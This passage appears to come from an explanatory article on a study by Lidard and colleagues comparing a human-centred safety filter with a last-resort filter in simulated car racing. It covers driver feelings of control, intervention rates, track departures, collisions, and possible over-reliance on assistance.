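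The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers with the human-centred filter felt significantly more in control and rated the drive as smoother and more satisfying. Frequent small corrections apparently disturb people less than less frequent, larger ones.

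This complicates the advice to use the least restrictive filter available. The theorem's perfect filter never alters a safe action, but people preferred the human-centred filter, which alters safe actions that would use up the margin too quickly. The best filter for a learning algorithm's reward may therefore not be the best one for a human driver.

Lidard and colleagues conclude that their filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with driving unassisted. The evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings for control, and although the difference was not statistically significant, a study with 25 to 29 people per group could easily have missed a moderate loss.

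The human-centred filter significantly reduced how often drivers left the track, but not how often they hit the other car. The researchers had deliberately not trained it against a hostile opponent. Guarding against an opponent that might swerve at any moment would have made side-by-side racing, and therefore overtaking, impossible, so they gave up the worst-case guarantee to keep the car from becoming too cautious to race.

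Drivers may also have come to rely too much on the filters. In the last session, when no one had a filter, lap times got longer in both filter groups, while drivers who had never had one kept improving. These differences were not statistically significant either, and twenty minutes of driving is too short to show how years of assistance would affect a driver's skill.
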